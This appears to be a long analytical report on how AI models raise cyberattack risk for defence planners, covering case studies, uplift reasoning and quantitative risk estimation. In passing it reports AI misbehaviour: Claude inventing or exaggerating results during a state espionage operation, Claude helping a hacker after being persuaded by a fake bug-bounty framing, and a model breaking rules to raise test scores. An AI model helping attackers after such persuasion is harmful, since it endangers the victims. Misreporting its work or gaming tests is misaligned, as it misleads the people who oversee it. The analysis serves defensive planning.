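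Some of the details count against Anthropic's interest, which makes them more believable. Anthropic acknowledged that only a few of the break-ins succeeded, that the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, and that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The case is reasonable evidence that a state group could hand much of its routine work to AI in 2025, but poor evidence that AI let the attackers do things they otherwise couldn't, because the group was already capable of espionage without it.

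The Mexican case is a closer example of a model upgrading an individual attacker. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that one unidentified hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies, starting in December, and had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. The hacker presented the work as a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Claude objected at first and then helped. The tax authority and the electoral institute said they had found no sign of a break-in, so the extent of the theft is disputed.

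If Gambit is right, one person did what RAND's scale would normally assign to a small syndicate. But parts of the Mexican government were already open to attack without AI. In 2022, before any comparable model was on the market, a hacktivist group called Guacamaya took about six terabytes of data from Mexico's defence ministry, roughly 40 times as much as this hacker took. The model may have spared the hacker the need for a team or saved a great deal of time, which would be an uplift, but the volume of stolen data doesn't measure it.

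Buchanan told ChinaTalk about a third case, involving malware called Voidlink. He remembered it as a ransomware operation that turned out to be the work of a few people, perhaps only one, who had an AI model write the code. Check Point, the security company that analysed the malware, described it instead as a toolkit for staying hidden on Linux cloud servers, but agreed that a single developer had probably directed an AI to write nearly all of it. The case concerns how fast one capable person can produce tools. Check Point saw no sign that the developer had used the toolkit on victims.

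### What a model supplies and what the attacker must bring

An attacker needs several things besides the ability to find flaws, and a model helps with them unequally.

The evidence is strongest for *technical skill*. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports success rates on the Firefox flaws of 1% for Anthropic's older model and 72% for Mythos Preview, though this tests only one skill on one program. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, accepts that the model is very good at finding bugs and useful for building exploits, but complains that his industry has forgotten "how organizations actually get compromised". Many intruders get in with a stolen password or through a known flaw that the owner never fixed, and a zero-day adds little to an attack that would have worked without one.

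The gain in speed is large for some steps. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers expected would take them weeks. The effect on a whole operation depends on how much of it was spent writing exploits. If an operation takes ten weeks and two of them go on the exploit, cutting those two weeks to a few hours still leaves about eight weeks. To shorten the rest, the model has to help with the slow steps too, such as learning how the victim's network is organised. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed that agents cut a "two-week task" to three hours, but he was talking about office work, so planners shouldn't apply that figure to hacking.

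ChinaTalk's guests thought there was an argument that AI would help attackers most with *persistence*, which means keeping access without being noticed, because an agent could learn what normal activity looks like and adapt to it on the spot. That is hard for a person working remotely. They expected less change in the last step of an attack, since stealing data would be much the same with AI. Reed likewise expects criminals, who today mostly steal or encrypt data and demand money, to stay inside networks to spy or alter records.

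Published tests can't yet show how well a model helps an attacker avoid detection, because AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders to hide from. The GTG-1002 agents sent requests several times a second, faster than any human operator could sustain, and Anthropic noticed them. An operator can tell an agent to work more slowly, but has to know that it should.

A model does not supply much *infrastructure*, such as untraceable servers, false accounts and ways to launder money. It can explain how to set these up, but someone still has to rent and pay for them without being identified. Using a commercial model also creates a new weakness for the attacker, because the developer can watch the requests and close the account. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, thinks it is "probably inevitable" that criminals, particularly in Russia,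 will use stolen logins or open-source models and train them to attack cheaply. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer cannot see the requests at all.

*Target intelligence* means knowing which network matters, who uses it and what on it is worth taking. Once an attacker is inside, a model helps a great deal because it can read stolen files quickly and suggest where to go next. Before that, it can draw mostly on public information. Nick Polk, who oversees federal cybersecurity at the White House budget office, made the related point at the May conference that attackers need access before they can exploit anything. His point applies most to classified networks, which are cut off from the internet, and least to software such as a web server that has to accept connections from strangers.

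*Tradecraft* is the judgement that keeps an operation secret and under control, such as knowing when to wait, which machine to leave alone, and whether an easy route in is a trap. Experienced services learn it over many operations, some of which fail. A model's training data includes a good deal of writing about tradecraft, but no published test measures whether an agent exercises it. The nearest evidence is discouraging for attackers. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude reported discoveries that turned out to be false, and METR found GPT-5.6 Sol breaking rules to raise its score in tests. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test might also ignore its operator's order to stay quiet.

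*Intent* comes entirely from the attacker. Mandia expects that fear of American retaliation will keep most hackers from "turning off the lights", whatever tools they have. Buchanan argued that a state with such a model would probably use it for spying, though North Korea would use it to make money, and that terrorists would have the most reason to cause disruption. Kaiser expected ransomware gangs to keep attacking hospitals and manufacturers, which were already their main victims.

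Capability can change intent indirectly, though, by making more victims worth attacking. An attacker who ignores small suppliers because each one takes a month to break into may take an interest if it takes an afternoon. The motive would still be money in Reed's examples of new crimes, which include insider trading on an industrial scale, using information stolen from many companies, and ransomware that hits a whole industry at once.

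The claim that anyone can have "nation-state capable tools with no training" is partly right about the tools. But a state service also has staff who know the target, infrastructure built up over years and experience of not getting caught. Rosiek's listener could gain one of the service's abilities and still lack most of the others.

### Why copying matters more than promotion

An attacker can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for, which they can't do with a human expert. For most targets, this ability changes the threat more than moving one attacker up a skill tier.

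A hypothetical attacker tries to break into ten defence suppliers a year and has a 10% chance with each, so on average one attempt succeeds. Moving the attacker up one tier might double the chance to 20%, for an average of two successes a year. Even an attacker who never failed would get only ten. If the attacker instead stays at 10% but can target a hundred suppliers a year, the average is also ten, and it keeps growing with the number of targets until the attacker runs out of suppliers or computing power.

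The number of copies one person can direct depends on how much human attention each operation needs. If AI does a share *a* of the work, and the rest takes a person as long as before, one person can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many operations. Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% for GTG-1002 gives a multiplier of 5 to 10. This is a large increase but far short of 1,000 Evan Peñas, which would require a model that does 99.9% of the work. Someone running 1,000 operations in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. The calculation is rough because Anthropic's percentage may not measure time, and agents may do extra work that people would have skipped. But it suggests that asking how often a person still has to step in is useful for judging any new model.

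As autonomy rises, each further percentage point matters more. Moving from 80% to 90% autonomy halves the work left to a person, which doubles the number of operations that person can run. Moving from 90% to 95% doubles it again. Developers are also making models more autonomous because customers want agents that finish long jobs unaided.

Buchanan found a precedent in WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread automatically from machine to machine in 2017, without AI or an operator directing each new infection. He attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, and put the damage from NotPetya at probably more than $10 billion. But NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, also hit companies around the world, including Russian ones. Automation also does not guarantee a large effect. By Buchanan's account, Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine's power grid by hand in December 2015, and when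 they tried again a year later with automated malware, the power was off for only about an hour.

Copies of one model are also less useful than the same number of different people. They tend to look in the same places, miss the same flaws and make the same mistakes, whereas a thousand human experts would disagree, and sometimes one of them would have an odd idea that worked. If every copy leaves a similar trace, a defender who learns to recognise one can also recognise the others.

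Raising an attacker's skill matters most against a single well-defended target. Suppose an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of getting into a particular command network on each attempt. A hundred independent attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time, and the first few would probably alert the staff. A more skilled attacker with a 10% chance per attempt would be far more dangerous to that network. For its few most sensitive networks, a defence ministry therefore needs to know whether a new model can do something no earlier tool could. For its thousands of contractors, bases and support systems, it needs to know how easily an attacker could use the model to repeat a moderately skilled attack.

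Individuals and small groups may also take up these tools sooner than large organisations. Louisiana State University's *Shaking Pandora's Box* argues that a lone hacker can start using AI at once, whereas an organisation first has to change its procedures. The Pentagon, for example, went through a court case, an exception and conflicting instructions to contractors on its way to Mythos Preview. Hostile bureaucracies face the same delay, so a large foreign service may need longer than a small criminal group to reorganise its work around AI agents, even if it gains more in the end.

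### Do novices or experts gain more?

Planners have to decide whether to worry more about the many people who could not hack before or about the few who already could. The evidence is mixed.

Ben Collier, a cybercrime researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleagues give the best reason to doubt that AI creates many new hackers. They examined discussions on crime forums and found that most members lacked the skills to benefit from AI tools. A person who cannot tell a working exploit from a broken one gains little from a program that produces both. This is strong evidence about forum members, but it may not apply to other attackers or other models. Skilled criminals often talk in private, people who succeed have little reason to post about it, and the forum members were not using Mythos Preview.

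Other evidence also suggests that models help experts more than novices. LSU notes that people still have to confirm what the model reports, which is slow and takes judgement. The operators behind GTG-1002 had to weed out Claude's false claims. Researchers who knew how to build good software around a mediocre model found the ten Chrome flaws that SANS describes. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) similarly presents finding flaws as only the start of the work. If all the other stages take skill, an unskilled attacker who finds a flaw with a model's help will get stuck at the next one.

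One sign that the model helps novices is that Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit overnight. They were not typical beginners, because they were professional programmers, used a test set-up built by colleagues and did not have to hide from anyone. Still, they could not have done it a year earlier. SANS similarly says that Mythos makes existing abilities more accessible, "especially for people who don't want to learn AI architecture". Experts have less room to improve on the tasks a model now does well because they were already good at them.

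Some of this disagreement is about whether to measure the gain as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a certain network from 1% to 10% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the expert's by half, but the novice has gained 9 percentage points and the expert 20. Which gain matters more to a planner depends on how many people of each kind would attack and how much harm each does after getting in.

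A deeper disagreement is over how much of the attack the model can do. If the model can't do some step, the attacker's skill is decisive. For example, an attack might have ten steps, nine of which the model completes with a 95% chance each. The tenth needs a person, and an expert succeeds at it 80% of the time and a novice 5%. The expert's overall chance is then about 50% and the novice's about 3%. If the next version of the model can do the tenth step as well as the others, both have about a 60% chance. The new version raises the expert's chance by about 10 points and the novice's nineteen-fold.

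This would explain how Collier's findings and the engineers' overnight exploit could both be accurate. Forum members were trying to carry out whole crimes with models that left several steps to them, whereas the engineers had a task that the model could finish alone. It also means that novices' gains could arrive suddenly, after a long period in which studies correctly find almost none. That point may be near for weak networks, where agents in AISI's tests complete a 32-step attack in some attempts and get stuck in others. On defended networks, agents must also stay hidden, and nobody has published a measurement of how well they do that.

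None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial, which would be the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers would randomly assign each participant, whether beginner or professional, to work with or without the new model. Everyone would attack the same cyber range while staff defended it. The group without the new model would need free use of search engines, standard hacking tools and older AI models, because real attackers have all of these. The difference between the groups' results would be uplift exactly as defined above, and session records would show which steps the model did and where people got stuck.

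Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in beginners' success from 5% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. With two groups of beginners and two of professionals, the trial would need about 300 people, each with a separate copy of the network and probably several days to work on it. The professionals would be hardest to recruit, since those with the most relevant experience work for intelligence services. Defence establishments are better placed than universities to run the trial because they employ such professionals, have many recruits who have never hacked anything, and own suitable cyber ranges.

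For each tier of attacker, an assessor can identify what stops most attackers today and look for evidence that the model can overcome it. For a beginner, the obstacle might be building a working exploit, which Mythos Preview has done for people without training. For a criminal syndicate, it might be the hours of skilled labour needed for each victim, which agents have already reduced. A leading state service may be short of people who understand a particular radar or weapons network, and no published test has shown a model replacing them.

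## Putting ranges on the risk

Planners need to know how many attacks to expect and how much damage they will do. To work this out, assessors have to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Tests of a model measure very little of this, so their estimate is always a range. Researchers have borrowed a method for producing such ranges from nuclear safety. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has applied it most fully to AI-assisted attacks.

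### From a capability finding to a risk estimate

The assessor starts by choosing one scenario, which names a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a way in. "Criminal groups attack defence suppliers through unpatched web servers" is narrow enough to estimate, whereas "cyberattacks on defence" is not. The assessor then splits the yearly loss into four inputs:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

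This is the risk formula from the first section, with the threat split into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. The split is useful because a new model can change each input separately. It may bring in new attackers, let existing ones try more often, make more attempts succeed, or make each success more damaging.

An attack succeeds only if several steps work, so assessors usually split the chance of success further. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods sorted under 14 aims, or "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to set out the steps of an attack and state their assumptions. Assessors estimate the chance that an attacker who has completed one step will complete the next, and multiply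 the results.

Splitting the attack into steps also shows where attackers get stuck. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early SaferAI paper, gives lateral movement (moving from machine to machine) as a step that might be a bottleneck without AI. If a model raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 50%, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed, whereas raising it from 90% to 100% makes the attack only 1.1 times as likely to succeed.

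The assessor estimates each input as a range, once without the AI model and once with it. A computer simulation then draws one value from each range, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. Assessors commonly report the middle 90% of the results, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Multiplying all the lowest values together and then all the highest gives a much wider range, because the inputs are rarely all at their extremes at once.

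### An invented example

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to break into defence suppliers, and 1% of attempts succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts and 10 incidents a year. Suppose a new model multiplies the number of attempts by between 1 and 5, and the chance of success by between 1 and 3. The number of incidents a year then ranges from 10, if the model has no effect, to 10 × 5 × 3 = 150, if both multipliers are at their highest.

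The number of attempts widens this range most. It alone could raise the total from 10 incidents to 50, while the chance of success alone could raise it only to 30. An assessor with time to research one input should therefore choose attempts. Learning that the multiplier for attempts is exactly 3 would narrow the range to between 30 and 90 incidents, compared with 20 to 100 if the assessor learned instead that the multiplier for success is exactly 2.

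If every value within each range is equally likely and the two multipliers vary independently, the middle 90% of simulated results runs from about 20 to 117 incidents, with a median of 55. But the multipliers may well rise together, since a model that works with little supervision probably also succeeds more often. If they rise in step, the middle 90% widens to between 13 and 139, so assuming independence would understate the uncertainty.

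The harm per incident can widen the range more than the two multipliers combined. If an incident costs between $1 million and $20 million, the cost varies by a factor of 20, compared with 15 for the two multipliers together. The yearly loss could then be anywhere from $10 million to $3 billion.

Chance also affects the number of incidents in any one year. If incidents average 10 a year and the threat does not change, about nine years in ten would have between 5 and 15. A planner who counted 15 in the year after a model's release would have little reason to blame the model.

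### What retries do to the estimate

The assessor also has to decide what counts as an attempt, because an attacker may try the same target many times. As the section on testing showed, a 30% chance of success per try becomes about 97% over ten independent tries at one target. One try at each of ten targets would instead produce three successes on average. The owner of a single important network would care about the 97%, while a ministry with ten suppliers would care about the average.

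Detection lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. If the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each failure and closing the way in for good, the attacker's chance falls from 97% to about 68%. With a 50% chance of detection, it falls to about 46%. Further tries hardly help the attacker in that case, because the attack will almost certainly have either succeeded or been shut out before the tenth.

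An attacker's chance of succeeding within several tries is also lower if the tries fail for the same reason. A 30% success rate might mean that the model always succeeds on three networks in ten and never on the other seven, perhaps because those have no flaw it can use. Ten tries would then leave the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen network at 30%. If instead the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the networks and never on the rest, ten tries give about 50%. AISI's three successes in ten came from a single range built to have a way through, so planners cannot use them to estimate how many real networks have none.

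Retries are also easy to count twice. If an AI agent lets a group try each supplier five times instead of once, the assessor can record either five times as many attempts or a higher chance of success per supplier, but not both.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied this method to nine scenarios, ranking the attackers on RAND's OC scale. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state service that steals missile and aircraft designs from a large defence contractor. Others cover ransomware, floods of traffic that take websites offline, and sabotage of electricity companies. They preferred attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help with, and dropped unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking the power grid.

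The team published the full baseline for one scenario, in which criminal groups of about ten people use ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Their estimate of how many such groups exist shows how much judgement goes into each input. They began with about 700 "affiliates", crews that rent ransomware from the gangs that write it. They assumed that 200 of these had the right size and skill, that 80 of the 200 attacked firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of the 32 got in through a software flaw. Their range for this input was 1 to 40.

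Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group a year, and the team settled on 200. It put the chance of success at 6.4% by multiplying the most likely values for nine steps, which were between 50% and 90%. With every step at the low end of its range, the chance would be about 0.1%, and with every step at the high end, about 43%. Each success cost the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. Multiplying these three inputs by the number of groups gave a loss of $102 million a year worldwide.

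To account for AI, the team needed to link test scores to attacks. They chose Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper by Murray and colleagues, explains that this format reduces overconfidence. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, and then answered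 again. They covered only the ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented specialists.

The table uses the simulated specialists' figures for the ransomware scenario because the paper reports those in the most detail. The number of successful attacks is the product of the most likely values in the rows above it.

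| Input or result | No AI | AI models of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks a year | about 130 | about 280 | about 620 |
| Yearly loss, middle 90% of simulations | not given | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

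The last column is probably the better guide to Mythos Preview and later models, because Mythos Preview scored near the top of the benchmarks Anthropic was using at the time. However, the column assumes that attackers have full use of the model. Barrett and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that attackers can get round its safeguards, but they left this step out because determined attackers usually could get round them.

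Most of the rise in the middle column comes from the chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any of the nine scenarios, which contradicts the previous section's argument that copying matters more than promotion. The simulated specialists reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and need more servers, and some human experts also doubted that groups would want to attack much more often. These are good reasons to expect a limit on how often criminals who fear arrest will attack, but they are weaker for a state service. The estimates also predate agents that could complete long attacks on a simulated network.

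### How far the experts differed

The human experts expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated experts did, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts gave much lower figures, sometimes 70% lower, for quantities such as the number of attackers and the harm per attack. Neither group's estimates can be checked against a record of real outcomes, so the gap between them is a measure of the uncertainty.

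The nine humans also disagreed with one another, mostly about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the main obstacle to joining a gang is not technical. For example, one gang, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to form without joining one, by reusing old ransomware code. One of the widest disagreements was over whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be better at persuading victims to pay.

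An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. The team measured this with a correlation, which would be 1 if each expert's ranges widened exactly in line with their distance from the group. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so at least one expert was often far from the group without being less certain. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it. Another gave the same answer however difficult the tasks became.

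The most puzzling result came from the scenario closest to defence, state espionage against a defence contractor. The expected loss fell when the simulated specialists considered the AI models of October 2025, partly because they reasoned that an unreliable assistant would slow down an already excellent intelligence service. Barrett and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of bad outcomes, but the simulated specialists tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ones.

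The team calculates the average of such a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. In an invented example, a range with values of 1, 10 and 100 has an average of 23.5, while one with values of 5, 10 and 15 has an average of 10. The average falls by more than half even though the most likely value stays the same. A lower average therefore does not by itself show that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

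Better data would reduce the reliance on opinion. Anthropic matched the activity of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to the ATT&CK list, and found that together they had used AI for all 14 tactics. This shows where attackers want help but not how often they succeed, because the company chose accounts with enough detail to classify and usually cannot see what happened to the victims.

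### Rare, very large losses

An average can hide the risk of a rare disaster. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack means an average loss of $100 million a year, almost the same as SaferAI's ransomware baseline, but a government would prepare for the two very differently. Barrett and colleagues accept that their method handles such rare events badly, and suggest reporting the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

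*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts ranges on the risk from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, like WannaCry and NotPetya. According to GovAI, the main obstacle to such attacks is the supply of "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give the attacker a high level of control, and spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about a scenario in which AI had made the ability to develop these exploits widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI considers every figure highly uncertain.

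Planners also have to allow for the chance that the ability does not spread. Suppose the chance of such a worm is 5% a year without that spread and 15% with it, and a planner thinks there is a 40% chance that the ability will spread this year. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes risk models called Bayesian networks, which link estimates in this way. SaferAI uses them too.

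### Stating probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts have to put such results into words that a minister or general will read correctly. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a classic CIA essay, described the task as judging how likely an event is, then finding words that convey exactly that judgement. According to a National Intelligence University paper, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among the US estimates that stated confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty.

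The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive gives analysts seven terms for likelihood and the probability each represents.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
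| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. A person who has never seen the coin might give the same probability, but with low confidence, and would change it after a few tosses.

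Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If they wrote "we have low confidence that attacks are likely to increase", some readers would take it to mean that an increase is improbable. In the invented example, with independent multipliers, about 70% of simulations give more than 40 incidents a year, which falls within "likely". An analyst could write:

> If criminal groups gain unrestricted use of this model, they will likely cause more than 40 incidents a year at defence suppliers, up from about 10 now. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on expert opinion and tests against networks without defenders. We assume suppliers' defences stay as they are. Reports that groups give up once defenders notice them would lower our estimate.

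The last two sentences follow the directive's advice to state key assumptions and to name evidence that would change the judgement.

A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and guesses that analysts use it less than 30% of the time. The writer has sat through debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. The complaint is fair for a quick phone call, but the scale is too coarse for rare disasters. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%. For a $10 billion attack, those yearly probabilities mean average yearly losses of $100 million and $500 million. Planners assessing such events need the number as well as the words.

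### The objection that the numbers are false precision

One table in SaferAI's results gives the most likely yearly loss from the ransomware scenario as $103,297,672.4354, although the middle 90% of simulations covers a 200-fold range. Barrett and colleagues say that their results are illustrative and that nobody should base decisions directly on them without further checks. But people can easily copy a figure like that into a briefing without the warning.

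One commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* went further. He argued that experts may agree on the narrow questions and still disagree about the total, and that multiplying their estimates then hides their uncertainty in a structure the organisers chose. That structure also leaves out reactions, since profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses push defenders to improve. He doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the impact of a model like Mythos Preview, and thought it better to show experts the model and ask them directly about the damage it could do.

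In the invented example, the reactions of suppliers and attackers matter as much as some of the inputs, and estimating the original two multipliers more carefully would not reveal their effect. If suppliers respond to a wave of attacks by halving the attackers' chance of success, the highest estimate falls from 150 incidents to 75. If the profits draw in another 100 groups, it rises to 300 instead.

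SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer one broad question may be imagining different attacks. They also value seeing which input causes a disagreement. They conceded they do not know whether these gains outweigh the errors from multiplying the inputs. They hope to use both methods and check one against the other.

They also cite the history of nuclear safety in their defence. In 1975 American regulators published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that a chain of minor faults was more dangerous than the single large failure that regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, happened in much that way. Regulators later set a numerical limit of one case of serious core damage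 per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

The precedent supports writing assumptions down where others can challenge them. It gives less support to the totals, because engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail and, unlike attackers, pumps and valves do not change their behaviour to defeat a safety system. The objection is therefore strong against a single dollar figure, but weaker against using the same calculation to find the input that matters most. An official who calls the risk "significant" without giving numbers is still making assumptions about attackers, attempts, success and harm, but nobody else can check them.

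## Revising the threat model

Any estimate of risk depends on a threat model, and planners wrote many current threat models before AI models like Mythos Preview existed. Planners often assumed that few groups could find new flaws, that staff had weeks to install a fix, and that a skilful attack was probably the work of a state. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Planners still have to work out which assumptions have failed, because some have held up well.

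### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write, adding that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date just as quickly.

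The agencies recommend that organisations limit their systems' outside connections, install security updates sooner, deal with software that its makers no longer support, control more strictly who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They admit that these measures are not new.

The statement contains no test results, incidents or probabilities, so planners cannot use it to estimate risk numerically. The agencies were writing to get company boards to act, which gave them a reason to use urgent language. But all six had to agree on the text, and several of them see secret evidence, so their warning about outdated assumptions deserves some weight. AISI's measurements support the warning. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by a little over half between reviews of a threat model, even if those reviews are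 quarterly.

### More capable adversaries

US Cyber Command's teams continually confront hostile hackers in networks abroad instead of waiting for them to reach American ones, an approach called persistent engagement. Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, a former head of the Marine Corps' cyberspace command, said in the spring that AI was likely to strain this approach, which the military had built around a small number of sophisticated adversaries. "It's insufficient by itself," Axios quotes her as saying. She still wanted American forces to be "sparring" as far from home as possible, but thought they also had to learn to "fight hurt", or keep operating after an attack has damaged their systems.

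Persistent engagement requires people who know a particular opponent's staff, servers and habits, and training them is slow. In a hypothetical example, a command has 40 teams, each able to follow one hostile group. The teams can cover 80% of the dangerous groups if there are 50, but only 10% if AI raises the number to 400. They would choose the worst groups and so prevent much more than 10% of the harm, but only the victims' own defences would oppose the other 360.

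It is uncertain whether the number will rise that much. AISI found open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and the gap may shrink further. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Distillation spreads ability without anyone stealing the model. But SaferAI's experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware groups, and Collier found that most members of crime forums lacked the skill to benefit from AI tools.

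Planners can split the old assumption in two. They can now more safely assume that many groups can find flaws in ordinary software, but they have much less reason to assume that many can run a long, quiet operation against a network with a good security team, because nobody has published a test of that ability.

### Less time to install fixes

Threat models usually state how long an organisation takes to install security updates and whether that is fast enough. Installing updates quickly does nothing against a zero-day, for which no update exists. Once the maker publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw, and every machine without the fix is at risk. A 30-day update routine was adequate as long as most attackers needed longer than that to build an exploit.

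In a hypothetical network, staff install every fix in 30 days. If attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, each fix is in place before the exploit is ready. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, each flaw leaves the network exposed for 28 days. With 20 serious flaws a year, an attacker who reached the network on a random day would find an average of about 1.5 usable flaws. Installing fixes in 14 days would reduce that average to about 0.7, but staff would have to install every fix within 2 days to eliminate this exposure again.

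Officials disagree about how much faster organisations can fix flaws. After AISI's latest tests, the NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, has said that telling people to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic" when AI agents attack faster than people can patch. The answer depends on the system. A ministry can update a public website the same day, but not a ship at sea or an aircraft whose computers need testing after every change. An untested update can disable working equipment. For ships and aircraft like these, the threat model should record the long exposure as a fact and list whatever else keeps attackers from reaching the flaw.

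Defenders also find flaws faster with AI, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but each flaw means another update to test and install, and that work has not sped up as much. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries that AI might improve faster at jobs such as exploiting flaws, where success is obvious, than at messier ones (*Beneath the Surface*, Harding, Withers and colleagues, 2026).

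MeriTalk reports that Travis Rosiek told the May conference in Washington that an organisation could be "fully patched, and it's not going to make a difference". He is right about zero-days, but he went too far, because many intruders still use flaws that have had a fix for months. His company also sells tools for recovering from attacks, which matter most if prevention fails.

### The Army's exercise of 27 April

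Eubank made his remark about patching after a half-day exercise at the Pentagon, which the Army called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. Fourteen senior executives took part, from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Cyber Command, Army Cyber Command and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point also took part. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation, designed and moderated the exercise.

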